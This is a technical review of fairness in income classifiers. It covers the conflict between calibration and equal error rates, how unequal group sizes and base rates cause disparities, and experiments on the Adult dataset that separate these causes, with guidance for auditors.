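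This is compatible with the finding by Liu and colleagues that better scores violate equalized odds more strongly, though the two seem to conflict. As a score approaches the best one possible with a given set of columns, miscalibration disappears and the whole remaining budget goes to imbalance. Adding informative columns shrinks the budget.

Elzayn and Goldin's conclusion that accuracy and fairness complement each other holds only for the kinds of unfairness in their equation. The equation excludes demographic parity, so a perfect classifier has a budget of zero but still selects men and women at rates 19.5 points apart. The equation's terms can also be positive or negative, so two large gaps in opposite directions can cancel out. Auditors should report each gap as well as the total.

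The conflict between calibration and balance also depends partly on having a yes-or-no label. Elzayn and Goldin constructed a case with a numerical outcome in which imperfect predictions are calibrated and balanced for both groups, even though the groups' average outcomes differ. The case requires restrictive conditions, but it shows that splitting income at $50,000 can create part of the problem.

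*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that satisfying any finite list of fairness measures leaves some other measure violated whenever the two groups' features are distributed differently, even if their base rates are equal. It also derives previously known conflicts between fairness measures for scores, including that a score distributed identically in both groups cannot mean the same thing in both if their base rates differ.

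Bargh and colleagues, from a research center of the Dutch justice ministry, criticize official guidance in the Netherlands for recommending demographic parity checks for risk-profiling systems without mentioning error rates. Investigators often have no reliable labels, so parity may be all they can check. But a system can pass that check even if its error rates are very unequal, and it can fail even if they are equal. Bargh and colleagues recommend finding out whether base rates differ before interpreting the result.

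### Whether reproducing a true difference is unfair

The theorems leave open whether a classifier is unfair if it merely reproduces a real difference between groups. Defenders of such a classifier usually appeal to calibration. If women and men with the same score are equally likely to repay, a lender who uses the same threshold for everyone treats equal risks equally. Kleinberg and colleagues add that without calibration, a decision-maker would have an incentive to treat people with the same score differently based on their group.

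Critics compare people with the same outcome. In the invented score table, a high-earning woman has a 44% chance of approval and a high-earning man a 69% chance, although their incomes would justify the loan equally. Elzayn and Goldin describe the principle behind this objection as horizontal equity, meaning that people who are alike in the relevant respect should be treated the same.

Chouldechova shows how a difference in false positive rates leads to harm. Under a simple sentencing rule, high-risk defendants get the maximum penalty and the others get the minimum. Among defendants who do not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between Black and white defendants is the difference in their false positive rates multiplied by the gap between the maximum and minimum penalties. She stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept that statistics alone cannot define. Liu and colleagues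 similarly argue that calibration is a sufficient standard only for someone comfortable with unconstrained machine learning in the application at hand.

The defense also depends on the difference being real. Bargh and colleagues consider loan repayment a fairly objective label because the bank can see who paid, but they are more doubtful about labels based on past human decisions, such as hiring.

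Balancing the recorded labels does not make them accurate. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites an experiment by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data until the base rates were equal. The results then met parity on standard measures, but a disparity of about 10% remained when they checked against data from audit studies, which test employers directly for discrimination.

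Adult gives weak support to the argument that gaps in selection rates reflect real differences between groups, because its joint-income label and the wives missing from the data make its 19.5-point gap an unreliable measure of how much less women earned. A lender with accurate repayment records has a stronger argument that such a gap reflects real differences in risk. But even accurate base rates don't justify refusing creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men.

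## How uneven group sizes produce unfair predictions

Unequal base rates and uneven group sizes can each make predictions unfair without the other. In the invented dataset with four men for every woman, an algorithm would have only 12 high-earning women to learn from, so its estimates would be less precise for women than for men. If women's incomes also followed a different pattern from men's, a classifier that applied one rule to everybody would mostly fit the men.

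### Imprecise estimates and shared rules

Suppose 60% of women with a certain job, education and working hours earn above $50,000. At a threshold of 0.5, the best prediction for them is positive. If the training set has only 10 such women, there is a 37% chance that five or fewer of them are high earners, and the algorithm would then predict negative for the whole type. With 100 such women, the chance of this mistake is about 3%. The mistake affects every later applicant of the same type, whereas sampling error in a test set only makes the classifier's measured rates less precise.

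The shared rule is a separate problem. In the invented data below, half of each sex works in construction and half in health care, and men outnumber women four to one.

| | Men above $50,000 | Women above $50,000 | Everyone above $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 60% | 30% | 54% |
| Health care | 30% | 60% | 36% |

Both sexes have a base rate of 45%. A classifier that uses only occupation predicts positive for construction workers and negative for health care workers. It finds 67% of the high-earning men and 33% of the high-earning women.

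Adding a million more records with the same mix would not help, because it would only make the 54% and 36% more exact. Equal numbers of men and women would bring both rates to 45%, and the classifier would then predict negative for everybody, treating the sexes equally but finding no high earners. A model that uses sex and occupation in combination would solve the problem, finding 67% of the high earners of each sex. Adding a sex column to an ordinary logistic regression would not be enough, because that model gives each column a fixed effect and cannot reverse the effect of occupation for women.

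Uneven group sizes matter little when attributes predict income in the same way for both sexes and the whole dataset is large, because men's records then also help to predict women's incomes. They also stop mattering when each group has plenty of records and the model is flexible enough to fit a different pattern for each.

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tested the role of a shared pattern on images and text. They varied one group's share of the training set from 0% to 100% while keeping the size of the set fixed. One classifier had to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. Its accuracy on red digits hardly depended on how many red digits were in the training set, because color doesn't affect whether a digit is odd or even. Its accuracy on low digits fell sharply as their share shrank, because training on high digits does little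 to help a classifier recognize which low digits are even.

In chest X-rays, accuracy for older patients was the same with or without older patients in the training set. In photographs of skin lesions, accuracy on images from one source fell by almost 10% when the training set had none from that source. Across these tasks, a group's share of the training data affected accuracy more when the model's internal representation separated the groups more strongly among examples with the same label. Alloula and colleagues did not test tables of survey answers, so an auditor cannot assume that the sexes in Adult are as interchangeable as red and green digits.

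### Noise, bias and variance

In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) split each group's error rate into three parts to show how much of the gap between groups more data could remove. They imagine drawing many training sets of the same size and training the same algorithm on each. The typical prediction for a person is the majority vote of the resulting classifiers.

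- Noise is the error that even the best possible rule would make with the available columns.
- Bias is the error that arises because the typical prediction differs from that best rule. This statistical meaning has nothing to do with prejudice or with label bias.
- Variance is the error that arises because a classifier from one particular training set departs from the typical prediction.

For group $g$, the average error rate over training sets is

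$$\text{error}_g = N_g + B_g + V_g$$

and the gap between women and men is

$$\left|(N_w - N_m) + (B_w - B_m) + (V_w - V_m)\right|$$

The equation holds for overall error and for the false negative and false positive rates separately. In yes-or-no predictions, variance is subtracted wherever the typical prediction is wrong, because a different prediction is then correct.

| Part | Typical cause | What reduces it |
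|---|---|---|
| Noise | The columns do not determine the label | New columns |
| Bias | The model is too rigid for a group's pattern | A more flexible model |
| Variance | Too few records | More records |

The estimate from 10 women is a problem of variance, and the occupation rule is a problem of bias. More records reliably reduce variance, but they may not reduce bias unless the model can become more flexible as the data grow.

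Chen and colleagues prove that if the noise differs between two groups, no model can have equal error rates unless it gets additional information or has more bias or variance than the best rule. Most fairness corrections add bias or variance, making predictions worse for one group to match the other. Chen and colleagues argue that this is justified only when the model is already close to the best possible and nobody can measure more columns. It is hard to check how close a model is because noise and bias are hard to estimate separately, though an auditor can estimate variance by retraining on resampled data.

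### Learning curves on Adult

A learning curve shows how an error rate changes as the training set grows. Chen and colleagues drew such curves for random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, on the 32,561 records of Adult's training file. They left out the sex column. With 80% of the records for training and the rest for testing, they got these rates:

| | Women | Men | Gap | Estimated gap with unlimited data |
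|---|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | 44.8% ± 6.4 | 38.8% ± 2.6 | 6.0 points | 4 points |
| False positive rate | 3.3% ± 0.8 | 11.1% ± 1.1 | 7.8 points | 8 points |

They then repeated the training 50 times at each of several training set sizes. Both error rates fell as the training set grew, and the gap in false negative rates shrank by 40% between 1,000 and 10,000 records. With Adult's proportions, a training set of 1,000 records includes only about 36 high-earning women, and one of 10,000 includes about 360.

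To estimate the last column, they fitted a curve of the form $\alpha n^{-\beta} + \delta$ to each group's error rate, where $n$ is the number of training records. As $n$ grows, the first term shrinks toward zero and the error rate approaches $\delta$. Even with unlimited data, high-earning women would be about 4 percentage points more likely to be missed than high-earning men, and the gap in false positive rates would not change.

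These floors are uncertain. Chen and colleagues ran the same kind of extrapolation on artificial data with a known answer and found the floor hard to estimate accurately. The current gap in false negative rates is also uncertain, since the margin of error for women is wider than the gap. The evidence that more data helped between 1,000 and 10,000 records is stronger than the estimate of 4 points.

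Chen and colleagues also estimated the noise in overall error by comparing each person with similar people. They put it between 10% and 19% for men and between 4% and 7% for women. Much of this difference follows from women's lower base rate, and more records cannot remove it.

New columns might help more in some occupations. Among executives and managers, about 12% of the sample, the forest missed 41.2% of the high-earning women and 15.7% of the high-earning men. In all other occupations, it missed 54.3% of the high-earning women and 46.1% of the high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the existing columns explain managers' pay better for men than for women, and that finer job categories could reduce the gap.

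Their test on book reviews had a different result. Only 18% of the reviews were of books by women, and star ratings were predicted less accurately for those books. The estimated error floors for female and male authors were almost identical, so the gap came from the data's size and mix or from the model. When they held the number of reviews for male authors fixed and added reviews for female authors, the error for female authors fell well below the error for male authors. Collecting more data from the smaller group can therefore work very well if the groups have similar error floors.

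### A scaling law for group and total counts

Chen and colleagues' curves treat a training set as a single quantity, but women can benefit from men's records as well as from their own. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, include both in a scaling law, an equation that predicts error from the amount of data:

$$\text{error}_g \approx \frac{\sigma_g^2}{n_g^{\,p}} + \frac{\tau_g^2}{n^{\,q}} + \delta_g$$

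Here $n_g$ is the number of records from group $g$ and $n$ is the total number of records. Only the group's own records can reduce the first error term, while records from any group can reduce the second. The last term, $\delta_g$, is the error that remains however many records are added.

The equation fits a case that Rolf and colleagues work out exactly. Suppose every feature has the same effect on income for both sexes, but women's incomes are lower by a fixed amount. A linear model estimates the shared effects from all the records, but estimating the fixed amount requires women's records. The error for women contains a term proportional to $1/n_w$ and another that depends on the number of features divided by $n$.

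An invented example shows how the three terms change as a dataset grows. Women are 20% of the records, both exponents are ½, $\sigma^2$ is 1.13, $\tau^2$ is 1.26, and the floors are 14% for women and 10% for men. At 1,000 records, the women's error rate is

$$\frac{1.13}{\sqrt{200}} + \frac{1.26}{\sqrt{1000}} + 0.14 = 0.08 + 0.04 + 0.14 = 26\%$$

| | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 records | 8 + 4 + 14 = 26% | 4 + 4 + 10 = 18% | 8 points |
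| 16,000 records | 2 + 1 + 14 = 17% | 1 + 1 + 10 = 12% | 5 points |
| Unlimited records | 14% | 10% | 4 points |

Sixteen times as many records cut the first two terms to a quarter. This narrows the gap from 8 points to 5, and unlimited data would narrow it only to 4. Balancing the sexes at 1,000 records, with 500 of each, would also narrow the gap to 4 points, with error rates of 23.1% and 19.1%. Neither more data nor balancing can remove the remaining 4 points, which are the difference between the floors.

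### What the scaling law shows on Adult

Rolf and colleagues trained random forests on Adult after removing sex and the "Husband" and "Wife" values. They first kept the training set at 10,771 records, the number of women in the training file, and varied women's share from none to all. Then they also varied the size of the training set and fitted the scaling law to overall error rates, with separate exponents for each sex.

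Once a group had at least 50 records, the total number of records affected its error rate more than the number from its own sex, for both women and men. In the fit for women, the exponent on the number of women was 0.018, so ten times as many women would shrink that term by only 4%. The exponent on the total number of records was 0.59, so ten times as many records in total would shrink the shared term by 74%. For men, the corresponding reductions were 38% and 68%, and the fitted error rate would not fall below 16% however many records were added.

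This fits the idea that much of the pattern in Adult is common to both sexes. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* similarly found that equal opportunity gaps on several datasets stayed nearly constant even when the training data included no one from the disadvantaged group.

But Rolf and colleagues measured overall error, which is a weak test for women in Adult because so few of them are high earners. The fitted values are also unstable, and Rolf and colleagues warn that a range of values can fit the same data. The estimated error floor for women was zero, which is implausible for income, and the term for the number of women is nearly flat, so it acts as a floor instead.

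In a task with photographs of animals and vehicles, by contrast, nearly all of the improvement came from a group's own records. On Adult, restoring the sex, "Husband" and "Wife" columns also made predictions worse for a group with a tiny share, probably because the forest had to learn sex-specific rules from very few people.

### The mix that gives the fewest errors

It may seem efficient to give a small group a small share of the data, since it contributes little to the overall error rate. Rolf and colleagues show that this can be wrong. If $\gamma_g$ is a group's share of the population, the share of the training set that minimizes the overall error is

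$$\alpha_g^* = \frac{(\gamma_g \sigma_g^2)^{1/(p+1)}}{\sum_h (\gamma_h \sigma_h^2)^{1/(p+1)}}$$

where the sum runs over all groups. The total number of records, the shared term and the floors drop out, because the mix of groups does not change them.

In the invented example, women are 20% of the population, $\sigma^2$ is the same for both sexes and $p$ is ½. The best training set is then 28% women. Because there are fewer women's records to begin with, adding one reduces women's error more than adding a man's record reduces men's error. At first, this larger reduction outweighs women's smaller share of the population.

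With 1,000 records, raising the share of women from 20% to 28% lowers women's error rate by 1.3 percentage points and raises men's by 0.2, while the overall rate falls by less than 0.1. In Rolf and colleagues' experiments, too, overall error was nearly flat over a wide range of group mixes, while each group's error rate varied considerably. A dataset designer can therefore often choose a mix that helps the smaller group with little loss of overall accuracy.

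When all groups have the same $\sigma_g$ and $p$, this rule gives every smaller-than-average group at least its population share. If the reference population is the 1994 workforce, which was 46% women, and the example's other assumptions hold, the best share of women is about 47%, compared with 33% in Adult. The assumptions do not hold well in Adult, since the fitted exponents for women and men differ by a factor of more than ten.

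Rolf and colleagues also tried to estimate the best mix of genres from a small pilot sample of book reviews. For a new dataset of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share of one genre ranged from almost zero to 82% across ten runs. They advise treating such a recommendation as one signal among many. On the Adult dataset, weighting the records in training instead of changing the mix had little effect.

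### When equal numbers are not enough

The scaling law assumes that a group's difficulty is fixed, without explaining its source. In *Bias-inducing geometries*, Sarao Mannelli, Gerace and colleagues (2022) built a mathematical model of a dataset in which they could vary possible causes one at a time. Each group is a cloud of points with its own center, spread and straight-line rule for the label. A single linear classifier learns from the mixture. They derived its accuracy for each group when the numbers of records and features are both very large and their ratio is fixed. The derivation uses a statistical physics method that lacks a complete proof, but simulations agreed with its results.

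When the groups had different rules and unequal sizes, the classifier favored the larger group, as in the construction and health care example. It could also favor the larger group when both had the same rule, if group membership was correlated with the label. This second effect was stronger when records were scarce, and it disappeared when the groups were the same size.

When each group supplied half of the records, the classifier was still less accurate for the group with more varied members. A group with only 10% of the records could have the higher accuracy if its members were very similar to one another. A more varied group needs more records to be described equally well, so half of a dataset may not be enough.

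In the model, training one classifier on everyone gave the smaller group better accuracy than training a separate one on its own records, as long as the groups' rules were similar enough and the whole dataset was not very small. Similarly, separate classifiers raised the error rates of both groups in preliminary tests by Chen and colleagues. The advantage of pooling depends on how alike the groups' patterns are, and in the construction example a separate rule for women would be far better.

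These results come from artificial data with smooth clouds of points and linear decision rules, and the fairness measure is the ratio of the groups' accuracies. They prove that equal representation does not guarantee equal accuracy, but an auditor cannot use them to determine how much the spread of women's and men's records matters in the Adult dataset.

### More data between 1994 and 2018

If small samples caused most of the disparity in income predictions, a much larger dataset should reduce it. Ding, Hardt and colleagues trained a gradient boosted decision tree on their reconstruction of Adult and another on ACSIncome, and measured each model's true positive rates for white and Black people.

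| | 1994 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 49,531 | 1,599,229 |
| Accuracy | 86.4% | 80.8% |
| True positive rate, white people | 58.0% | 66.5% |
| True positive rate, Black people | 46.5% | 51.7% |
| Gap | 11.5 points | 14.8 points |

The newer dataset has 32 times as many records, yet the gap is 3.3 points wider. The classifier found a larger share of high earners in both groups, but it improved more for white people.

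Ding and colleagues attribute the persistent gap to social inequality reflected in the data. Because Black and white people still have different base rates, calibration conflicts with equal error rates, and adding more records does not remove that conflict.

In face recognition, a large enough model can in principle make almost no errors for any group, so the gap in error between groups can shrink to nothing as the data grow. After researchers exposed the poor accuracy of commercial systems on darker-skinned women, IBM retrained its system on more diverse images and reported a tenfold drop in its error for them. The lowest achievable error for income prediction is almost certainly far above zero, because age, occupation and education do not fully determine a person's income.

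The comparison is not a controlled test of dataset size, because the two datasets come from different surveys and years, have different columns, and probably define income differently. A cut-off of $50,000 also selects a larger share of people in 2018 than in 1994. The 1994 figure of 46.5% is imprecise, since Adult has only 534 high-earning Black people among its complete rows, and a test set with 30% of them would give a margin of error of about eight points. The comparison shows that 1.6 million records were not enough to close the gap, but it does not establish that the gap grew.

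Extra records can also come from people who differ from those the model will be used on. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, trained classifiers on 1,000 intensive-care patients from one of 12 hospitals and then added 1,000 from the same hospital or another. At one hospital, every addition improved accuracy overall and for both white and Black patients, but nearly every addition reduced it for patients in the "Other" group. Raising a group's share of the training set had no statistically significant relationship with accuracy for that group. The tests used only 400 patients per hospital, so they could have missed modest gains for small groups, but the results don't support the idea that more data helps everyone.

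An auditor can check whether more records of the same kind are likely to help before anyone collects them. The auditor trains the classifier several times on a tenth, a quarter, half and all of the training set, and plots each group's true and false positive rates on the same test set. If the women's true positive rate is still rising at the full size while the men's has leveled off, more records from women will probably narrow the gap. If both have leveled off at different values, the auditor should look instead at the model, the missing columns and the difference in base rates.

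## Separating the two causes by changing the training data

To separate the effects of group sizes and base rates in Adult, an auditor changes the group sizes in one version of the training set and the base rates in another, then tests every resulting classifier on the same unaltered rows. A learning curve shows whether more records of the same kind would help, but it cannot separate the two effects because a larger sample would have the same share of women and the same base rates.

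### Four versions of the training set

The test set must stay the same. If the auditor also removed low-earning women from it, the women's selection rate would rise even if the classifier's decisions did not change. The number of training rows must also stay constant, because a smaller training set can make predictions worse whatever its composition.

Each version below has 9,000 rows from Adult's training file. The "unequal" versions keep a 20-point gap in base rates, close to the real one.

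| Women's share | Base rates | High-earning women | Other women | High-earning men | Other men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Unequal (10.7% and 30.7%) | 320 | 2,680 | 1,840 | 4,160 |
| Half | Unequal (14% and 34%) | 630 | 3,870 | 1,530 | 2,970 |
| One third | Equal (24%) | 720 | 2,280 | 1,440 | 4,560 |
| Half | Equal (24%) | 1,080 | 3,420 | 1,080 | 3,420 |

Every version has 2,160 high earners, because a classifier trained on more of them would predict high income more often for everyone. The last version uses nearly all of the 1,179 high-earning women in the file, which is why the design has only 9,000 rows.

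The auditor should draw the rows at random within each of the four cells. In *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness*, Borza, Estornell and colleagues (2024) tried two ways of raising a group's share in intensive-care records from many hospitals. Drawing patients at random from all hospitals improved predictions for the group or left them about the same. Choosing hospitals that had many patients from the group sometimes made predictions worse for everyone, because the mix of hospitals changed too. Adding women from another survey year to Adult would risk the same problem.

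Equalizing the base rates at 24% raises the rate among women from 10.7%, which multiplies their odds of a positive label by 2.6. If the classifier can recognize women, directly or through proxies, a woman whose accurate score is 0.30 will get about 0.53 and pass a threshold of 0.5. A man whose accurate score is 0.55 will get about 0.47 and fail. The gap in true positive rates should therefore shrink on the unaltered test set, but the scores will no longer be accurate there, so the auditor also has to check accuracy.

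Fixing the total, the overall base rate, the women's share and the base-rate gap also determines the number of high and low earners of each sex, so the design cannot hold those numbers constant. Balancing the sexes nearly doubles the number of high-earning women, from 320 to 630, and equalizing the base rates raises it to 720. An improvement in either version could come partly from these extra examples. Repeating the whole design with 3,000 rows would show how much the number of examples matters.

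For each version, the auditor repeats the drawing and training with perhaps 20 random seeds and records each sex's selection rate, true positive rate and accuracy, along with the gaps between the sexes. Using more seeds averages out random variation in the training draw but does not reduce the margin of error from the test set, which has only about 590 high-earning women. But because every model is tested on the same rows, the difference between two versions' gaps is usually more certain than either gap alone.

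If balancing the sexes in the training data narrows a gap by the same amount whether or not their base rates are equal, group size and base rates affect that gap separately. If the amounts differ, the effect of group size depends on the base rates, and the auditor should report both amounts.

### Removing women and flipping their labels

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon and colleagues altered training data in two ways and tested the classifiers on unaltered rows. They either removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group, or relabeled 20%, 80% or all of its positive members as negative. They repeated each experiment ten times. These are the averages for logistic regression on Adult by sex.

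| Change to the training set | Women's true positive rate | Men's true positive rate | Gap | Selection-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 61% | 8 points | 18 points |
| 20% of women removed | 53% | 62% | 9 points | 18 points |
| 80% of women removed | 53% | 62% | 9 points | 18 points |
| All women removed | 41% | 62% | 21 points | 20 points |
| 20% of high-earning women relabeled | 40% | 61% | 21 points | 20 points |
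| 80% relabeled | 7% | 60% | 52 points | 25 points |
| All relabeled | 5% | 60% | 55 points | 25 points |

Removing four out of five women from the training data made almost no difference, but relabeling one in five high-earning women did as much damage as removing every woman. Balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, fell only from 77% to 73% even when all of these labels were wrong, so an auditor who checked only that figure would have missed most of the harm.

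Removing 20% of the women takes away the same number of correct high-earning examples as relabeling 20% of the high-earning women, but relabeling also keeps those women in the data as low earners. If the classifier can identify women, relabeling multiplies each woman's score by 0.8, so her true probability of being a high earner must be at least 62.5% for her score to reach a threshold of 0.5. When 80% of the high-earning women are relabeled, such a classifier cannot give any woman a score above 0.2. The actual classifier still found 7% of the high-earning women, probably because it could identify sex only imperfectly from the other columns.

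The jump after removing every woman probably has a cause specific to Adult. Ceccon and colleagues kept the relationship column, and 745 of the 1,179 high-earning women in the training file are wives. A classifier trained only on men can learn that husbands often have high incomes, but it has almost no rows marked "Wife" from which to learn the same about wives. The results below show that this jump was unusual. They are gaps in true positive rates, in percentage points, from logistic regression for tabular data and neural networks for images.

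| Dataset and groups | Unaltered | 80% removed | All removed | 20% relabeled | All relabeled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 8 | 9 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Adult, marital status | 36 | 37 | 29 | 43 | 63 |
| Crime rates of US communities, race | 33 | 30 | 28 | 39 | 67 |
| COMPAS, race | 17 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Employment (American Community Survey), race | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| German Credit, age | 7 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
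| Chest X-rays, sex | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Skin photographs, skin type | 9 | 11 | 11 | 16 | 28 |

For marital status in Adult, removing all unmarried people from the training data narrowed the gap. A likely reason is that 45% of the married people were high earners, so a classifier trained only on them gave unmarried people scores that were too high and approved more of them.

Ceccon and colleagues conclude that researchers overemphasize underrepresentation in training data and that wrong labels matter more. When they tested the two problems together, with 20% of the labels wrong, leaving the disadvantaged group out of training gave a smaller gap in six of the eight cases than including it did. They infer that omitting a group can be better than including it with biased labels. The evidence for this is thin, because the difference was clearly larger than the variation between runs only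 for marital status. For sex in Adult, it was 1 point with a standard deviation of 8.

They urge readers not to use these results as an excuse for neglecting inclusion. They advise using scarce, carefully labeled records from a small group for testing first and training second. This advice suits Adult, where the shortage of high-earning women limits the precision of every test.

These experiments differ from the design above in two ways. Ceccon and colleagues do not mention replacing the removed rows, so the training set apparently shrank by about a third when all the women were removed. Relabeling also widens the base-rate gap by making labels wrong, whereas the four-version design changes the gap by choosing different rows with their original labels.

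### How proxies direct the damage

Ceccon and colleagues then removed columns one at a time, starting with the one most strongly correlated with the protected attribute, and repeated the relabeling after each removal. Wrong labels widened the gap less as the proxies became weaker. The effect was larger in Adult, where the other columns identify sex almost perfectly, than in the employment data.

A classifier can give women lower scores because of their wrong labels only if the data contain proxies, which are other features that indicate sex. Without proxies, the wrong labels lower everybody's scores. This happened with COMPAS, which has weak proxies for race. The positive label in COMPAS means that a defendant did not reoffend. Changing that label to negative for every Black defendant who had it lowered the true positive rate from 68% to 7% for Black defendants and from 85% to 22% for white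 ones. The gap hardly changed, although the classifier now missed most positives in both groups. A support vector classifier, another common method, found no positives in either group, so its gap was zero. An auditor therefore needs each group's rate as well as the gap.

### The Data Bias Profile

Ceccon and colleagues combined three measures into a Data Bias Profile, a short numerical summary meant to accompany a dataset. They developed it partly because European rules require developers of high-risk AI systems to look for bias in their data but do not specify how. The profile consists of the representation difference, which compares group sizes, the AUC for predicting the protected attribute, which measures proxies, and a "separation difference" for label bias:

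$$\text{SD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\text{AUC}_{m,w} - \text{AUC}_{w,m}) + (\text{AUC}_{m} - \text{AUC}_{w})\right]$$

Here $\text{AUC}_{m,w}$ is the probability that a classifier ranks a high-earning man above a low-earning woman, and $\text{AUC}_{w,m}$ is the probability that it ranks a high-earning woman above a low-earning man. The other two terms compare high and low earners of the same sex. A positive value means the classifier separates high from low earners more easily when the high earners are men.

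On nearly all the datasets, each measure changed with the kind of damage it corresponded to, while the other two stayed roughly steady. Ceccon and colleagues used the profile to predict which correction would work. Adult by marital status had strong proxies and a high separation difference, and deleting the most correlated column sharply reduced its gaps. The employment data had weak proxies, and the same step barely changed its gaps.

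A large separation difference does not prove label bias. In the invented table of calibrated scores from the discussion of base rates, every label is correct, yet the separation difference is 0.17. A high-earning man outranks a low-earning woman 94% of the time, counting ties as half, while a high-earning woman outranks a low-earning man only 70% of the time. When both people are the same sex, the high earner outranks the low earner 89% of the time among men and 78% among women.

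### Varying the mix without a base-rate gap

Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024), in *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, came closer to changing group size alone. They drew samples of 1,100 rows from Adult and set the share of women to 15 values between 1% and 99%. Half of each sex earned more than $50,000, so base rates were equal in every sample. A sample with 10% women, for example, had 55 women and 495 men in each income group. In a parallel series, they kept the number of women and men equal and varied the share of high earners. They trained six kinds of classifier on 50 random splits of each sample.

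Changing the share of women had little effect on any of the fairness measures, but changing the share of high earners had a larger effect on some of them. With few high earners, the gap in true positive rates became unstable, while the gaps in selection rates and accuracy were steadier.

The small number of high earners explains much of this. If 1% of 1,100 people are high earners, a test set with a third of the rows has about four high earners, two of them women. The women's true positive rate can then only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Without using a classifier, Brzezinski and colleagues listed all 553,270,671 ways to divide 56 people among the true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives of two groups. The proportion of results with exactly equal true positive rates rose when positive labels were rare. They treated all the results as equally likely, which is not the case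 with real classifiers, but in any small test set a gap of zero may reflect a lack of people to compare.

The test rows came from the same altered samples, so performance was also hardest to measure for the smallest groups. Since the base rates were always equal, the experiment does not measure the effect of the base-rate gap.

Borza and colleagues kept Adult's natural base rates and varied group shares in the training data from 0% to 100%, in finer steps of 5 points. Each training set was the same size as the smaller group. They trained gradient boosted trees and averaged the results over ten splits of the data. For sex, race and age, the gaps in AUC and true positive rates were substantial, and changing the shares had limited effect except when one group was completely absent.

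More flexible models helped more. When Borza and colleagues used more and deeper trees, the gaps between women and men in AUC, true positive rate and true negative rate generally narrowed. Overall performance also improved at first, but AUC fell moderately with at least 200 trees of depth 5 or more. This suggests that part of the gap in Adult arises because the models are too simple to capture the pattern among women, and that adding more women to the training data would not fix this part on its own.

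They also derived a formula for a simple case with one feature, where the error in each group depends only on its own records. The expected difference in error between groups 0 and 1 is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\left(\frac{\sigma_0}{\sqrt{n_0}} - \frac{\sigma_1}{\sqrt{n_1}}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of records in a group and $\sigma$ is the amount of noise in its labels. The difference is zero when $n_0 = (\sigma_0^2/\sigma_1^2)\,n_1$, so a group with twice the noise needs four times as many records. Both terms shrink as the data grow, which fits the small effect of group shares in a dataset as large as Adult.

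### Patterns in the error rates

An auditor can also look for the cause by examining the direction of the errors. Pombal, Cruz and colleagues (*Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions*, 2022) used more than 500,000 applications for accounts at a European bank, about 1% of them fraudulent. They assigned each applicant to an invented group, A or B, so that they could control how the group related to the rest of the data. They made ten versions of the data for each setting, trained six kinds of model and set the threshold so that 5% of legitimate applicants were flagged. A positive prediction harms the applicant, because the bank refuses the account.

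| What differed between the groups | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Size only, up to 99% against 1% | Equal error rates on average, but large differences in either direction in single runs |
| Fraud two or four times as common in A | More false positives and fewer false negatives in A |
| Fraud harder to recognize in A from the other columns | More false positives and more false negatives in A |
| Legitimate applicants in A falsely labeled as fraudsters | More false positives in A |

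Much of the variation between runs in the first row could come from the test set rather than from what the models had learned. If applications arrived evenly over the eight months of data, the two months used for testing contained about 125,000 applications, and a group with 1% of them would have only around a dozen fraud cases.

The random forest that Chen and colleagues trained on Adult fits the second row, with more false positives among men and more false negatives among women. Men have the higher base rate, so they are group A. If women's incomes were simply harder to predict, women would have more errors of both kinds. This pattern points to base rates as the main cause, but wrong labels for high-earning women could also produce it.

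In the fraud data, when the groups differed only in their fraud rates, hiding the group from the model was enough to balance the error rates. This worked because the invented group had no proxies. Adult has strong proxies, so the result does not carry over. When fraud was harder to recognize in one group, hiding the group widened the gap in false positive rates. Random forests, the fairest models in the other settings, were the least fair in this one. Pombal and colleagues conclude that unfairness arises from the combination of data and model, so an auditor should run the experiment with the kind of model the lender will use.

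### Why some studies find that group size matters

Much of the apparent disagreement between these results and the title of *Representation Matters* is about how small a group must be to count as underrepresented. In that paper, Rolf and colleagues found that overall error on photographs of animals and vehicles rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training set. On Adult, overall error changed much less with the proportion of men and women, though the best mix still included both. Ceccon and colleagues likewise saw no effect on Adult until they removed every woman.

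A small share of a large dataset can still be many people. If Ceccon and colleagues used the 45,222 complete rows, removing 80% of the women left about 270 high-earning women for training. In the experiment by Borza and colleagues, a 5% share was roughly 700 women, about 75 of them high earners. Neither result applies to a lender with 1,000 records.

Chen and colleagues found that more data narrowed the gap in false negative rates on Adult, but they added records of both women and men. Borza and colleagues changed the ratio of women to men and kept the total constant. The two results are consistent if men's records improve predictions for women almost as much as women's own records do, as the scaling law that Rolf and colleagues fitted to Adult implies.

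The choice of outcome measure also matters. Rolf and colleagues measured overall error, which high-earning women barely affect, while Ceccon and colleagues measured true positive rates. Removing all women from the training data led to a gap of 30 points in their random forest and 21 points in their logistic regression.

The similarity of the groups may explain the rest. Alloula and colleagues tested whether a group benefits more from a larger share if it was rare in earlier training, if the model initially did badly on it, or if its labels were unbalanced. None of these predicted the benefit consistently. Only the separation between the groups in the model's internal representation did. Alloula and colleagues also proved a limit for a model whose internal features stay fixed while only its final decision rule changes:

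$$|\text{change in a group's accuracy}| \le 2\varepsilon + |\text{change in overall accuracy}|$$

Here, among people with the same label, $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference between the two groups' probabilities of having internal features in any one range. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.02 and overall accuracy stays constant, changing the mix can shift a group's accuracy by at most 4 percentage points.

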